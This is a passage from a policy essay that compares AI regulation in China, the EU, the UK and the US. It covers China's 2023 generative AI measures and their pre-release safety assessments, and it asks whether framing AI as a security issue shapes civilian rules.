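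This partly answers Stritzel's question about what an audience's acceptance could mean under a dictator. Beijing can take exceptional measures without votes, but it needs the cooperation of the local governments and private companies that carry out much of its AI strategy, which can respond with enthusiasm or do the minimum. Zeng thinks the approach helps persuade them but could also make Chinese AI inward-looking and nationalistic, which would hurt the industry it is meant to help.

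Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, says that ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders fear both falling behind the United States and losing control over ideology at home. The first fear reflects rivalry framing, and the second reflects a kind of hazard framing in which the referent object is the Communist Party's rule. China responded by regulating and promoting generative AI at the same time.

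The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. Companies must prevent their services from producing content that threatens state power, national unity or "core socialist values". A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilize people.

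Under technical guidance from 2024, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for an assessment. When the developer tests the model on a sample of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it ought to answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

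Companies in China have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbot companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft of these rules would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human response when a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable their human-like custom agents as the final rules approached. Regime security doesn't easily explain rules about emotional dependence, so Chinese regulators evidently have ordinary reasons to regulate too.

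China can regulate AI heavily while treating it as a security matter because the government fears what AI might say to the public, and it can address this fear by controlling services before release. It has no similar reason to stop companies from training more capable models, which it wants for economic growth and competition with the United States. The 2023 measures exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public. Baidu could keep improving its chatbot while regulators assessed it.

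Rivalry with the United States may nevertheless have softened the rules. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese policy moves between control and growth, depending on how leaders see the country's technology and economy. The 2023 measures fit this account. The April draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version, released in July, required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy and added passages encouraging innovation. China's economy was weak that summer, and its companies were trying to catch up with OpenAI. But companies and legal scholars had also criticized the draft, so it is unclear how much the fear of falling behind contributed.

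### Whether China's rules are civilian brakes

China's pre-release assessments are civilian brakes in the literal sense of the term, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is not part of the army and companies that fail an assessment cannot launch. In 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court also held an AI company liable for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman and ordered it to prevent further infringement.

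But the CAC shares its staff and leadership with a Party commission that Xi Jinping heads, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was among the agencies that issued the 2023 measures. The national legislature does not reject what the Party leadership wants, and judges answer to the Party. If the leadership decided that assessments were slowing China down, no one outside it could make it keep them. In the United States, by contrast, the Senate stopped the 2025 moratorium even though the president's party held the majority.

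In *State, society, and market*, Chen and Xu (2025) study the protection of minors and the regulation of content. They conclude that companies and society help to shape the rules, rather than the state simply giving orders. The changes to the 2023 draft support this conclusion, but people can influence a government without being able to stop it.

The Chinese rules therefore seem to restrain companies but not the government. They may help prevent AI companies from releasing dangerous products, but they offer much less protection against the state's own use of AI.

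### Four governments and four questions

| | European Union | United Kingdom | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides?** | Parliament and the Council make the law; the Commission enforces it; courts can review its decisions | Ministers; the institute tests and advises | The Party leadership and agencies, particularly the CAC | The president and his officials; state legislatures, as there is no federal statute |
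| **By what procedure?** | Legislation, then published enforcement rules | Voluntary testing | Administrative rules, often after comments on a draft; assessment before release | Executive orders and letters; state laws |
| **How much is public?** | The law, the threshold and the procedure | Many test results | The rules, but little about individual assessments | State laws, but not the threshold for federal previews |
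| **Slower or faster?** | Conditions on frontier models; a delay for high-risk duties | No compulsory delay for frontier models | Slower public release, with state support for development | One suspension of 18 days; otherwise little compulsory delay |

Britain and the United States both lack a national law on frontier AI, although British ministers talk much less than American officials do about winning a race with China. The EU and China both have binding rules, although the EU left national security out of its law and China put it at the centre. These four cases can't establish whether framing AI as a security issue affects civilian regulation.

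The four governments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of security framing on their rules. Suppose only three things affected the rules: whether rivalry framing was strong, whether the legislature was independent, and whether the country had a large frontier AI industry. Even simple yes-or-no answers would produce eight possible combinations, and four governments can cover at most half of them. China has both strong security framing and a legislature that doesn't oppose the leadership. To tell which of the two explains its rules, one would need to compare it with a similar one-party state that didn't treat AI as a security matter.

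The EU is especially hard to compare with the others. It has no army, and its treaties leave national security mainly to member states. Its main power is regulation, so its officials might have regulated AI whatever they thought about China. It also has few frontier developers that could lobby against the rules or move abroad.

The four governments also influence one another, so they are not four independent cases. British ministers watched what Washington did before deciding on a bill. Chinese officials reacted to an American chatbot, and Zeng argues that DeepSeek's later success increased American anxiety. If the United States dropped its fears about China, the other three might change their rules without changing how they framed AI at home.

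Even the framing is hard to compare, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute is therefore hard to convey in Chinese, and counting mentions of security in Chinese and British documents would measure different things.

Comparing one government with itself avoids some of these problems. China's two versions of the 2023 measures came from the same regulator under the same constitution, three months apart. Minutes of meetings held between the two versions could show whether officials changed the text because they feared the United States, because companies complained, or because no chatbot could have met the original requirement, but the Chinese government is unlikely to publish them. Britain's records should be easier to obtain eventually, and ministers' papers might show how often national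 security came up when they decided to delay the frontier AI bill.
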